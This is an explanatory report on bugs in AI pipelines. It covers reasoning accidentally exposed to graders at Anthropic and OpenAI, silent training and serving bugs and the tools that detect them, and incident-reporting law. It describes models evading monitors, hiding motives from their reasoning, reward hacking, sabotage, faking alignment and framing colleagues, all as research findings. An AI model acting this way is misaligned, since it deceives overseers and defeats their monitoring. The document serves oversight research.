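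In the published version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It had no strict policy against this, and METR's questions had revealed "internal miscommunications". This was not clearly a bug, because the company had no settled intention that the software failed to carry out. Anthropic moved away from the practice in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

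The exposure weakened one of the report's arguments. Anthropic had reasoned that a model with a deceptive motive would almost certainly reveal it in its reasoning. METR replied that training could teach a model not to write about such motives, especially if there had been pressure on its reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

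Two technical errors followed in 2026. Anthropic disclosed the smaller one in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later described it in a critical post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The error exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples. Most of these came near the end of training, a stage that Redwood thinks may have an unusually strong influence on the finished model.

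In its February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrongly stated that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. On April 7, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the new Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed a larger error that had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The update repeats the earlier assurance but adds the word "generally".

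The larger error was in the training environments, each of which combines a task with the tools for doing it and the code that calculates the reward. In some environments, the reward code had access to the chain of thought. This affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes (attempts at a task), all in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. Redwood later gave 8% as the share for all three models, but Anthropic's figure is for Mythos Preview.

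Reward code can have access to the reasoning without scoring it. For example, a program that only compares a final number with an answer key would ignore the rest of the text. But in some cases the code with access included reward models, whose scores may depend on anything in the text they are given. The 8% is best read as an upper limit on the share of episodes in which the reasoning could have directly changed the reward.

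Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, though it considers some effect plausible. In one of its tests, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When writing long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports another possible sign, which came from tools that examine a model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts, they indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't say so in writing. Training on the reasoning could produce both results, but so could Mythos Preview being far more capable than earlier models.

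Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model solved them just as well, so it wasn't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. This result is more reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the change that Baker and colleagues observed, because a model that leaves a thought out would pass the same test.

The error affected only three areas, so comparing those with others might be more informative. A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether Mythos Preview's control over its reasoning differs between those areas and software engineering. If a difference appeared in Mythos Preview but not in a similar model that the error hadn't affected, that would be good evidence that the exposure mattered.

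### What OpenAI's detector found

In its post about Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system that automatically detects when training scores the chain of thought. When OpenAI used the system to check earlier training runs, it found that graders had been given the reasoning of several models it had since released. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected graders had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of a model's attempts at tasks).

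| Models | Exposed share of training | Cause | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 | Not published | No strict policy, miscommunication | METR's questions, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples | Technical error | Anthropic's system card, 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview | Separate technical error | Anthropic's risk update, April 2026 |
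| GPT-5.4 Thinking and other OpenAI models | 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Graders had access to the reasoning | OpenAI's detector, disclosed May 2026 |

OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did not substantially affect how well a reader can monitor these models. It let Redwood Research staff read an early draft of its account and added answers to their most important questions. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI but finds gaps in the evidence.

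As part of that evidence, OpenAI compared two graders, one that could see the reasoning and one that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. A large effect from seeing the reasoning would have shown up, but the graders' ordinary disagreement could hide a small one. For example, if changing the instructions alters 3% of the scores, nobody would notice that seeing the reasoning alters 1%.

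Redwood suggests that OpenAI could calculate a more informative number by taking the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning and dividing it by the normal spread of rewards during training. This would indicate how much of the reward depended on the reasoning.

OpenAI's other main argument uses a monitorability score, a general measure of how useful a model's reasoning is to someone monitoring its behaviour. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that the score was unaffected. The repeat is stronger evidence because it compares two versions of the same training. In a single run, the score could stay steady even if it would have improved without the exposure.

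OpenAI also scored the reasoning on purpose in experiments. In all but one, the scoring affected more samples than it had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties. But a model might stop mentioning a rare bad motive after much less training, or much more, than it takes to change its general tone.

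### Could a rare warning sign disappear unnoticed?

Redwood tests OpenAI's evidence with a hypothetical case. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned in its reasoning that it wanted to gain power, and that the grader scored those trajectories lower but otherwise ignored the reasoning. Suppose also that during training the model stopped mentioning the goal but still had it.

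Neither of OpenAI's main arguments would rule this out. The grader's scores would change in only one affected trajectory in a thousand, far less often than graders disagree anyway. The monitorability score would hardly move either, because the rest of the reasoning would be the same. Even if OpenAI calculated it from 10,000 similar transcripts, only about ten would differ.

These trajectories would be a tiny part of the whole training run:

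$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

That is 15 in every million. Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as large, apparently by mistake. The difference matters because its argument then depends on how much training those trajectories amount to. Redwood guesses that the run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, the graders would have seen the reasoning in trajectories totalling 150 billion tokens, and the ones that mentioned the goal would account for 150 million of those.

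A simplified calculation gives some idea of how fast the mentions would disappear. Let $m$ be the probability that the model mentions the goal, $f$ the share of trajectories in which a grader sees the reasoning, and $\Delta$ the number of points that a mention then costs. Mentions lower the average reward by $f\Delta m$. Suppose also that a single adjustable number $\theta$ controls the tendency, with $m = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Reinforcement learning moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the reward, at a rate proportional to

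$$-f\Delta\, m(1-m)$$

When $m$ is small, this gives

$$\frac{1}{m_t} = \frac{1}{m_0} + \eta f \Delta t$$

where $m_0$ is the starting probability, $m_t$ the probability after an amount of training $t$, and $\eta$ the step size. Halving the probability therefore takes an amount of training equal to $1/(\eta f \Delta m_0)$. A thought that the model writes down in 0.1% of trajectories takes roughly 100 times as much training to halve as one that it writes down in 10%. With $f$ at 1.5%, it also takes about 67 times as long as it would if graders saw the reasoning every time, as the monitor did in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

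Rarity therefore makes the change harder to measure but also slower. The calculation gives only rough proportions, because real training algorithms rescale their updates and a model has billions of weights. Redwood similarly assumes that an effect one ten-thousandth as strong needs ten thousand times as many trajectories, and knows of no strong evidence against this.

Whether the mentions would disappear thus depends on the length of the run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood considers it plausible that even the tiny affected fraction involved more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject. With the arithmetic corrected, the run would have to be ten times longer for this to hold in the 0.1% case. A frontier model's run may still be that long, but the scenario is somewhat less worrying than the review suggests.

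OpenAI may have good reasons to dismiss the scenario. Its staff told Redwood they thought it unlikely, though they couldn't share why. People or automated monitors may have read enough transcripts to notice a model expressing such goals once in a thousand attempts, but they might have missed the loss of something less striking.

Even in this scenario, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action if the model tried to carry one out. But OpenAI would have lost an earlier warning that the model had bad goals. The company might then trust the model too much, or use its output to train a successor with the same goals, which its reasoning also wouldn't reveal.

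Redwood's reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that news of the exposure would otherwise have caused. The reviewer puts the chance that the exposure taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things at about 3%, and adds a question mark to that figure. Both figures are one person's judgement and depend on trusting OpenAI to some extent. The reviewer calls OpenAI's post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that the company selected evidence in its own favour.

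### Other pressures on the reasoning

A model's reasoning would not be fully reliable even if graders never saw it. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from older models. Those models had learned from still older ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The effects of exposing reasoning to graders can therefore pass to later models even after engineers fix the code, much as ChatGPT's goblins did.

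Training on the answers can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Claude sometimes reasons in the answer itself, where graders are supposed to score it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that this is one of the main reasons Claude's chain of thought reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, and that the accidental exposures contributed less.

Even the KL penalty, which usually keeps a model's text natural, may make a model's reasoning less faithful to its actions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a set of programming tasks and asked them not to exploit those weaknesses, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning. In a run without the KL penalty, the reasoning matched what the model did, but in a run with the penalty it didn't. One possible explanation is that the original model would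 rarely write a plan to disobey its instructions, so the penalty discourages writing one. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares just two runs.

Redwood thinks inheritance from older models and training on answers may well matter more than the small amount of accidental scoring of reasoning at OpenAI. It warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on the accidents, though these are much easier to prevent.

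### Checks that take hours or weeks

Redwood can only speculate about how the errors at Anthropic happened. It suspects that many groups were writing training environments at the same time, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

Its simplest proposal is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code or reward model receives. If 8% of them contain reasoning, the chance of finding at least one is

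$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

At OpenAI, where the error affected 1.5% of trajectories, the chance would be about 78%. For the smaller error in Opus 4.6, which affected under 0.01% of samples, it would be at most 1%, and a reader would need to check about 30,000 examples for a 95% chance. The reader would also have to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, and Anthropic's miscommunication over Opus 4 suggests that this can't be assumed.

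A different, automated check could cover far more examples by altering only the reasoning in recorded trajectories and recalculating the reward. If the reward changes by more than it normally varies between repeated gradings, the reward code is using the reasoning. A grader could still pass this check if it receives the reasoning but the reasoning rarely affects its score, so it would be safer to search the grader's input for the reasoning as well.

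Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training about two weeks. Sampling environments is harder before a first training run, when engineers may not yet have a representative set. But a check after training those two models could have kept the error out of Mythos Preview.

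OpenAI's automatic detector is a process of this kind, and Redwood thinks it may reliably prevent the problem there. Anthropic's change of practice after Opus 4 did not prevent the later technical errors. In its April update, Anthropic wrote that the mistakes it had found while developing Mythos Preview reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Redwood argues that similar mistakes could eventually be catastrophic. It doesn't treat these errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's risk reports relied little on the chain of thought and the company had probably taken more care over the measures the reports did rely on.

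## Why do tests miss these bugs, and what catches them?

The leading laboratories don't publish figures on how often bugs change their models' behaviour. The best substitutes come from open-source software, whose developers discuss faults in public. Their reports suggest that software for training and serving models often gives wrong results without crashing, and that finding the cause can take months. Tests miss many of these bugs because nobody knows exactly what a correct model would have written. The most successful detectors avoid this problem by checking the calculation rather than the text.

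### What public bug reports reveal

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* drew its 929 bugs from reports that developers of five open-source engines had closed by December 2024. Some of the bugs that didn't crash the engine were still noticeable, including hangs, slow answers and features that plainly didn't work. Only about 14% of the total gave wrong output or left a hidden fault that raised no error.

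In 102 cases, the engine produced the wrong text. The most common sign was garbled characters (36%), followed by meaningless text (20%), answers that differed between machines or settings even with randomness switched off (17%), abnormal length (15%) and repeated strings (13%). A reader would notice most of these at once. Plausible but worse answers have no category, perhaps because users who get them tend to blame the model and don't report an engine fault.

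To find these quieter faults, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, searched the reports on two engines, vLLM and SGLang, for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage". They found 90 silent errors, of which developers had resolved 70. Among those 70, the most common symptom (43.8%) was text that looked fine but scored lower on standard tests. Of the causes, 30.6% lay in the engine's general logic, 25.5% in the code for a particular model, and 24.5% in the kernels that run on the chips. The remaining 19.4% came from rounding, with no mistake in the logic.

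One of these errors lowered the score of Gemma 3, a Google model, by nearly 30% on a test of common sense when it ran on the vLLM engine. In a sample question, the correct total for sandwiches, chips and cookies, with delivery fee and tip, was $29. On vLLM, the model correctly worked out $15, $3 and $2 for the food, then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. vLLM reported no error. Its developers followed wrong explanations for months before they found that vLLM limited every layer of the model to a recent stretch of text, when only some layers should have had that limit.

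Training software has similar problems. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traced 88 silent training errors to their causes. Users' own code caused 32%, training frameworks caused 32%, and mathematical routines, hardware and compilers caused most of the rest. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 296 reports in one year that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority. Wrong output from the compiler accounted for 19.2% of them, almost the same share as crashes. One such bug kept OLMo, an open language model, from converging in training.

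Silent bugs can be hard to find but easy to fix. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined 308 resolved bugs in three frameworks that spread a model over many chips. Developers fixed 48% of them by changing ten lines or fewer. Finding the right lines is harder, because nearly every kind of cause can produce any of the common symptoms, and an engineer may need a large, expensive cluster to reproduce the bug.

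These percentages are shares of bug reports, not of requests or training runs, so they don't measure how often harm occurs. A popular program can have a long list of bugs and still work well nearly all the time. Most of the studies include only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and resolved. They also cover public software, while companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI write much of their own, which is probably more complicated but may be better tested. The figures do show that wrong results without a crash are a routine kind of failure in the software studied.

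### Why ordinary tests fail

A test of a payroll program can compare its output with the correct salary, but *torchtest2* describes neural network code as "a numerical program whose correct output is unknown". Engineers can calculate the right answer for one small step, such as picking the top few tokens, but not for a whole essay, so they rely on the model's score on a set of questions.

Randomness makes a lower score or a bad answer easy to dismiss. InfoQ reports that when users complained about Claude in August 2025, the bad answers at first looked like normal variation. Switching off the random choice of tokens helps only partly, since two correct programs can still round numbers differently and produce different text. A tester therefore can't require identical output and has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

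Many faults also affect only some of a service's users, as Claude's routing bug did. A rough calculation shows why a general test would struggle to detect this. If a model answers a share $p_1$ of test questions correctly before a change and $p_2$ after it, the number of questions needed for each version to tell the difference from chance is about

$$n \approx \frac{4\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

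Suppose a model normally scores 90% on a test, and a fault lowers the score to 60%, but only on servers that handle 1% of requests. The overall score drops to 89.7%. To detect that drop at two standard errors, a common threshold, a tester would need about 81,000 questions for each version. If the tester used only the affected servers, 15 questions for each version would be enough.

Testers don't know in advance which servers to pick, but they can test each server configuration separately. Three kinds of chip, five models, two context lengths and two number formats make 60 configurations, and 15 questions on each come to 900. At that threshold, chance would produce one or two false alarms per round, so testers would have to repeat the tests that raised alarms. This still takes far fewer questions than testing the whole service with 81,000.

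That approach works only if the questions trigger the fault. Li, Li and colleagues checked whether five automatic compiler-testing tools could find known bugs in PyTorch's compiler. Together the tools found 33.8% of the bugs, but none of those in the stage that records a model's structure. Operations other than calculations often trigger the bugs in that stage, and the tools never put such operations into their test models. The researchers then had a language model rewrite existing tests to recreate the conditions that had triggered earlier bugs. This exposed 23 new bugs, 14 of which PyTorch's developers marked as high priority.

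An average score can hide a serious failure even when the test triggers it. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of finding none. If the test does find one, the average score falls by a tenth of a percentage point. A service that handles ten million requests a day would give about 1,000 dangerous answers in that time.

### Learning rules from healthy training runs

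In 2022, Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 chips. The software split most layers between several chips but kept a full copy of some small layers on each chip, and these copies needed to stay identical. Training software commonly shrinks any update that is too large, a step called gradient clipping. Because of a bug, the software clipped updates to the small layers on the first chip only, so the copies slowly diverged.

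The loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for ten days. According to Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, the developers found it by luck while investigating a different problem, before anyone had used the model. Merging the copies and limiting the damage took nine more days.

The same researchers built TrainCheck, a tool that watches for broken rules inside the training program. "These copies must stay identical" is a typical rule. Writing such rules by hand would be slow, and they would go out of date as the libraries change, so TrainCheck works them out from training programs that are known to be healthy, such as the official examples that come with a library:

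1. While a healthy program runs, the tool records its calls to the training library and every change to the model and to the optimizer, the component that updates the weights. For each table of numbers, it stores only a short fingerprint, which is enough to tell whether two tables are equal.
2. It proposes rules from general templates. One template covers values that always stay equal, and another covers a call that always brings about a certain change. It discards the rules that the records contradict.
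3. Many rules hold only under certain conditions, so it searches the records for those conditions. For BLOOM, the weights must match across chips only in layers that the software has marked as not split.
4. During the real run, it records just what the rules require and reports any violation, along with the rule.

In a small reproduction of the BLOOM bug, clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in a single value is enough to trigger the alarm. The rule TrainCheck applied came from a small example program that used a different number format, so engineers can learn rules from one program and apply them to another.

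The researchers tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors they had reproduced. It caught 18 within one training step of the fault. Methods that watch the loss, accuracy and similar curves caught two in total, and in both cases the model had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck identified the exact cause of ten of the 18 errors it caught and came close for the other eight. Of the two errors it missed, one stopped training too early because of a miscounted total, and the other corrupted the saved copy of the model. TrainCheck doesn't track the variables involved in either.

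TrainCheck also helped explain six errors that were still open. In one, a user had spread a model over several chips and found that it no longer learned. TrainCheck reported that the update step wasn't changing any of the model's weights. The library had rebuilt the model with new weights, but the optimizer was still updating the old ones.

TrainCheck raised few false alarms in 63 healthy programs. Its bigger weakness is probably its dependence on the examples. If an official example contained a bug, TrainCheck would presumably learn the faulty behaviour as a rule. It also checks the training process but not its goal. A flipped reward sign would break none of the rules described here, because the weights would still change and the copies would still match.

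Testing the model alone, before training begins, is much quicker but finds fewer of the bugs that occur in practice. Torchtest2 runs 18 checks on one small batch of data in about a second. One check replaces a single example in the batch and confirms that the model's answers to the others stay the same. This check found a real bug in a widely used image model. When the tool's developer planted bugs in 191 unfamiliar models, it detected 78% of the bugs. But of the 18 real errors that the TrainCheck researchers had released, only three were of a kind it could detect. The developer recreated two of those three, and torchtest2 flagged both. A high detection rate on planted bugs can therefore be a poor predictor of the share of real bugs a tool will find.

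### Comparing a program with one that engineers trust

Software that runs on one chip is simpler than software that spreads the same work over thousands, so it is less likely to contain mistakes. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the single-chip version to check the multi-chip one. The tool gives both programs the same starting weights and data, runs each for one training step, and records the inputs and outputs of every part of the network. In the multi-chip version, these values are split across chips, so the tool reassembles them using the engineer's short notes on how the software should have split each part.

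For each part, the tool then calculates the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A$ holds the simple program's numbers, $B$ the complicated program's, and the bars stand for the overall size of a table of numbers. Even correct programs round differently, so the error is never exactly zero, and it grows as the calculation passes through more layers. To find out how much error is normal, TTrace runs the simple program a second time with its inputs changed by about as much as rounding would change them. The difference between the two runs sets the limit for each part. In the paper's examples, bugs caused errors about 100 times the size of the format's basic rounding error, while correct programs stayed close to it.

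An early mistake makes everything calculated after it wrong, so a list of differences doesn't show where the fault began. TTrace therefore gives each part correct inputs and tests it separately.

The researchers tested TTrace on Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework from Nvidia. It detected all 11 known silent bugs they had reproduced and found three new ones, which Nvidia confirmed. One of the known bugs made the software pick the wrong entries from the table that turns tokens into numbers. TTrace detected it in 54 seconds, while the usual method of comparing loss curves took 4,000 training steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to show a 3% difference.

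The simple program has to fit on one device, and the largest models are too big for that. Engineers can test a smaller model with the same code, which exposed many bugs in these experiments but would miss any that appear only at full size. A clean result also applies only to the combination of settings the engineer tried.

Gu and colleagues apply the same idea to serving. Their tool, Ekka, compares a fast engine with Hugging Face's slower standard version of the same model. The two programs divide the work differently. For example, vLLM performs in one step a calculation that the standard version performs in three. Ekka has a language model read both programs, match the corresponding parts and write short pieces of code that put their results into the same form. For each pair of parts it then calculates

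$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

$X_T$ is the fast engine's result, $X_R$ is the standard program's result in the same low precision, and $Y_R$ is the standard program's result in high precision. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the fast engine's only error is rounding, that error should be about as large as the standard program's, and $R$ should be close to 1. Ekka looks for the earliest part at which $R$ rises above 1.5 and stays there. This limit separated correct parts from faulty ones well. $R$ was at most 1.41 for 99% of the correct parts and between 3.13 and about 1,094 for the faulty ones.

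For each error, Ekka lists three parts that may be at fault. In tests on 17 real errors, the list included the faulty part in 80% of first attempts, and in at least one of five attempts for 88% of the errors. Each diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also diagnosed four unresolved errors, and the engines' developers confirmed all four diagnoses.

These results cover only errors that were practical to reproduce. The researchers used 12 of the 36 errors in their survey that were of the type Ekka handles, plus five newer ones. Nine of the others needed models too large for their hardware, and the rest needed special chips, old software, unsupported features or rare timing. Ekka is also run only after somebody suspects a fault, and it is less suited to errors in how an engine schedules and directs requests, so it would probably not have helped with Claude's routing bug.

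Comparison with a trusted result can also expose faulty chips. Engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, look for them by rerunning the exact training work that led to a failure, on the same data, because some chips go wrong only on particular inputs. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that this method resolved 40 incidents.

The same principle might have caught OpenAI's sign error in seconds, although none of these tools seems able to detect it. The bug came from a refactor, so the old code could have served as a reference. An engineer could have stored the total rewards of a few continuations before the change and recalculated them afterwards, and the reversed sign would have shown up as a mismatch. This comparison wouldn't help with the reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally exposed to graders if the code had included it from the beginning, because an earlier version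 would have contained the same error. To catch that, engineers have to check directly what the grader receives.

### Releasing slowly and stopping quickly

When a bug gets past every test, a developer can still limit the harm by giving a new version to a small share of users and comparing them with everyone else. Real use supplies far more data than a test does. Suppose people normally give a thumbs-down to 2% of the answers they rate, and a bug raises this to 2.1%. Distinguishing that increase from chance takes about 80,000 ratings from the new version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many from a small fraction of them.

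A slow release helps catch a bug only if the bug makes something measurable worse. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in a small trial because users liked it, so a longer trial might have given OpenAI more confidence in it. The trial also has to last long enough for the fault to appear. One Claude Code bug, for example, affected only sessions left idle for an hour.

Companies can also ask their staff to use the version that customers get. Employees often have newer builds and unusual settings, so their everyday work tests a product that nobody else uses. But this catches only the faults that staff can see, and Anthropic employees who used the public version of Claude Code still missed the deleted reasoning.

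During training, there are no customers to report problems. In a conference talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) described the usual monitoring as coarse, noisy signals that engineers sample only occasionally. Checks inside the program can raise an alarm within a step or two, but an alarm alone is useful only if somebody can act on it. An automatic pause can stop training even when nobody is awake, unlike the stop cord that OpenAI's researchers proposed, which a labeller has to pull.

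Engineers may hesitate to stop an expensive run for what could be a false alarm, but BLOOM's case suggests that they should usually pause anyway. In ten days, 384 chips provide about 92,000 chip-hours, or 8.5% of the 1.08 million that Yu, Niu and colleagues give for the whole run. An hour's pause would have used 384 chip-hours. If the bug had ruined all ten days of work, pausing for an hour at every alarm would have been worthwhile even if only one alarm in 240 was real. The true loss was smaller, because the developers could merge the diverged copies, so a larger share of alarms would have had to be real to justify the pauses. A smaller share would be enough for a bug that teaches a model to do something dangerous.

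Stopping a faulty service is simpler than repairing a faulty training run. A company can return users to the previous version, as OpenAI did after an update made its model flatter users. To repair a training run, engineers need a checkpoint saved before the fault began, so they have to keep old checkpoints and know when the fault began. They can tell when it began if a check runs at every training step, but they can't be sure if the only sign is a gradual decline in a test score.

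### Which bugs would a developer have to report?

The public has mostly learned of bugs because developers chose to disclose them, as Anthropic did on its status page in September 2025. Laws have begun to require reports of serious incidents, but the two main ones, in California and the European Union, define an incident largely by the harm it causes. Few of the bugs described so far would have to be reported under them.

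*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- access to a model's weights, or changes to them, without authorisation, if this causes death or injury
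- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain serious crimes without human oversight or escapes control
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

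The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads "directly or indirectly" to certain harms, as quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems (2025). The harms are death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, contains a separate commitment to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. Some deadlines apply even when a developer only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the code.

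The table applies both sets of rules to three cases, as if they had been in force at the time.

| Case | California's law | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flipped sign, 2019 | No report: the model was far too small and nobody was injured | No report: the model was far too small and no serious harm is known |
| Claude's serving bugs, 2025 | No report: none of the four kinds applies | Report only if a faulty answer led to serious harm |
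| Reasoning exposed to graders, 2025–26 | No report: the developers made the error, and the models deceived nobody | No report unless serious harm followed |

The two sets of rules differ most clearly on serving bugs. If one of Claude's corrupted answers had contributed to a patient's death, it could have counted under the European definition as a malfunction that indirectly led to a death. California's law would have required a report only if the death resulted from loss of control of the model. The law doesn't define that phrase, but a garbled answer seems a poor fit for it.

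Exposed reasoning is closest to the fourth kind of incident in California's list, because it can make a model's deception harder to detect. But the law requires developers to report deception that has happened, not damage to their ability to detect it. A company could therefore lose much of its ability to monitor a model without having to report anything, and might not find out if the model later deceived it.

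Other parts of the law apply to this error indirectly. Large developers must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If Anthropic's wrong assurance in February 2026 about the training of its models' reasoning counts as such a statement, it could raise the question of whether this exception applies. Nothing suggests bad faith. Whether the assurance was reasonable might depend on how easily the company could have checked it, and Redwood thinks a few hours would have been enough. ALLAI notes that the European code similarly requires signatories to send regulators a report on a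 model's risks and safeguards before releasing it. A developer that counts readable reasoning among those safeguards would have to describe it in that report.

Companies' own safety frameworks could also require them to disclose bugs. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The law doesn't require it to cover ordinary bugs or near misses, so any commitment to report those has to come from the company.

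Developers may fear that a report will count against them. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, notes that the European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. According to the commentary, the Commission also wants companies to keep records continuously, because the information about what led to an incident may be gone by the time a company learns of it. Such records are especially important for bugs, since an engineer without the old code, settings and requests may never be able to reproduce the fault.

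Even a reported bug may not become public. In California, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymous and combined form. The summary could show how many serious incidents there were but leave out the technical details other engineers would need to look for the same bug in their own software.

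## Would the same bug do more harm in a more capable model?

The 2019 sign-flip bug affected a model that wrote 24 tokens at a time, so the worst it could do was write text that disgusted its readers. Current models can break into computers and work unattended for hours, and there are four reasons to expect bugs in them to do more harm. A training error on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. A model that takes actions can turn a mistake in its surroundings into real damage. A bug can spoil the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe. And AI now writes much of the pipeline's code, perhaps faster than anyone can review it.

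### Errors that spread to other subjects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant that wrote insecure code without telling the user. The examples covered only programming, but the trained model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users want.

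A bug would usually mix a few bad examples into many good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested such a mixture by training GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions and did as well as before on a test of truthfulness. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. A tester who asked only about fishing trips would need 33 questions for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned answer. If only one question in 1,000 were about a fishing trip, the tester would need about 34,000.

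Anthropic reported a related effect in November 2025, using programming tasks from its own production training. Its researchers first showed a model some ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, either by training it on invented documents or by putting hints in the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the model then learned reward hacking, or getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. In separate evaluations, the model cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to be better aligned than it was.

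Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used open models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but their other misconduct varied a lot. In a test that gave models a chance to frame a colleague, those that had learned to cheat from invented documents alone did so at rates from 15% to 65%. The most extreme examples came from runs in which a misconfiguration gave some models both the invented documents and the hints. Misconduct wasn't notably more frequent in those runs overall, and the experiment was meant to produce bad behaviour anyway.

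In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on tasks with many ways to cheat and left the models to discover them. Both learned to cheat often, and one often wrote "let's cheat" first, but neither showed any new misconduct in tests of sabotage and similar behaviour. Both did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on bad examples, as Betley's group had done. An accidental flaw in the reward may therefore spread less than an accidental batch of bad examples, although the researchers can't rule out that their training was too weak.

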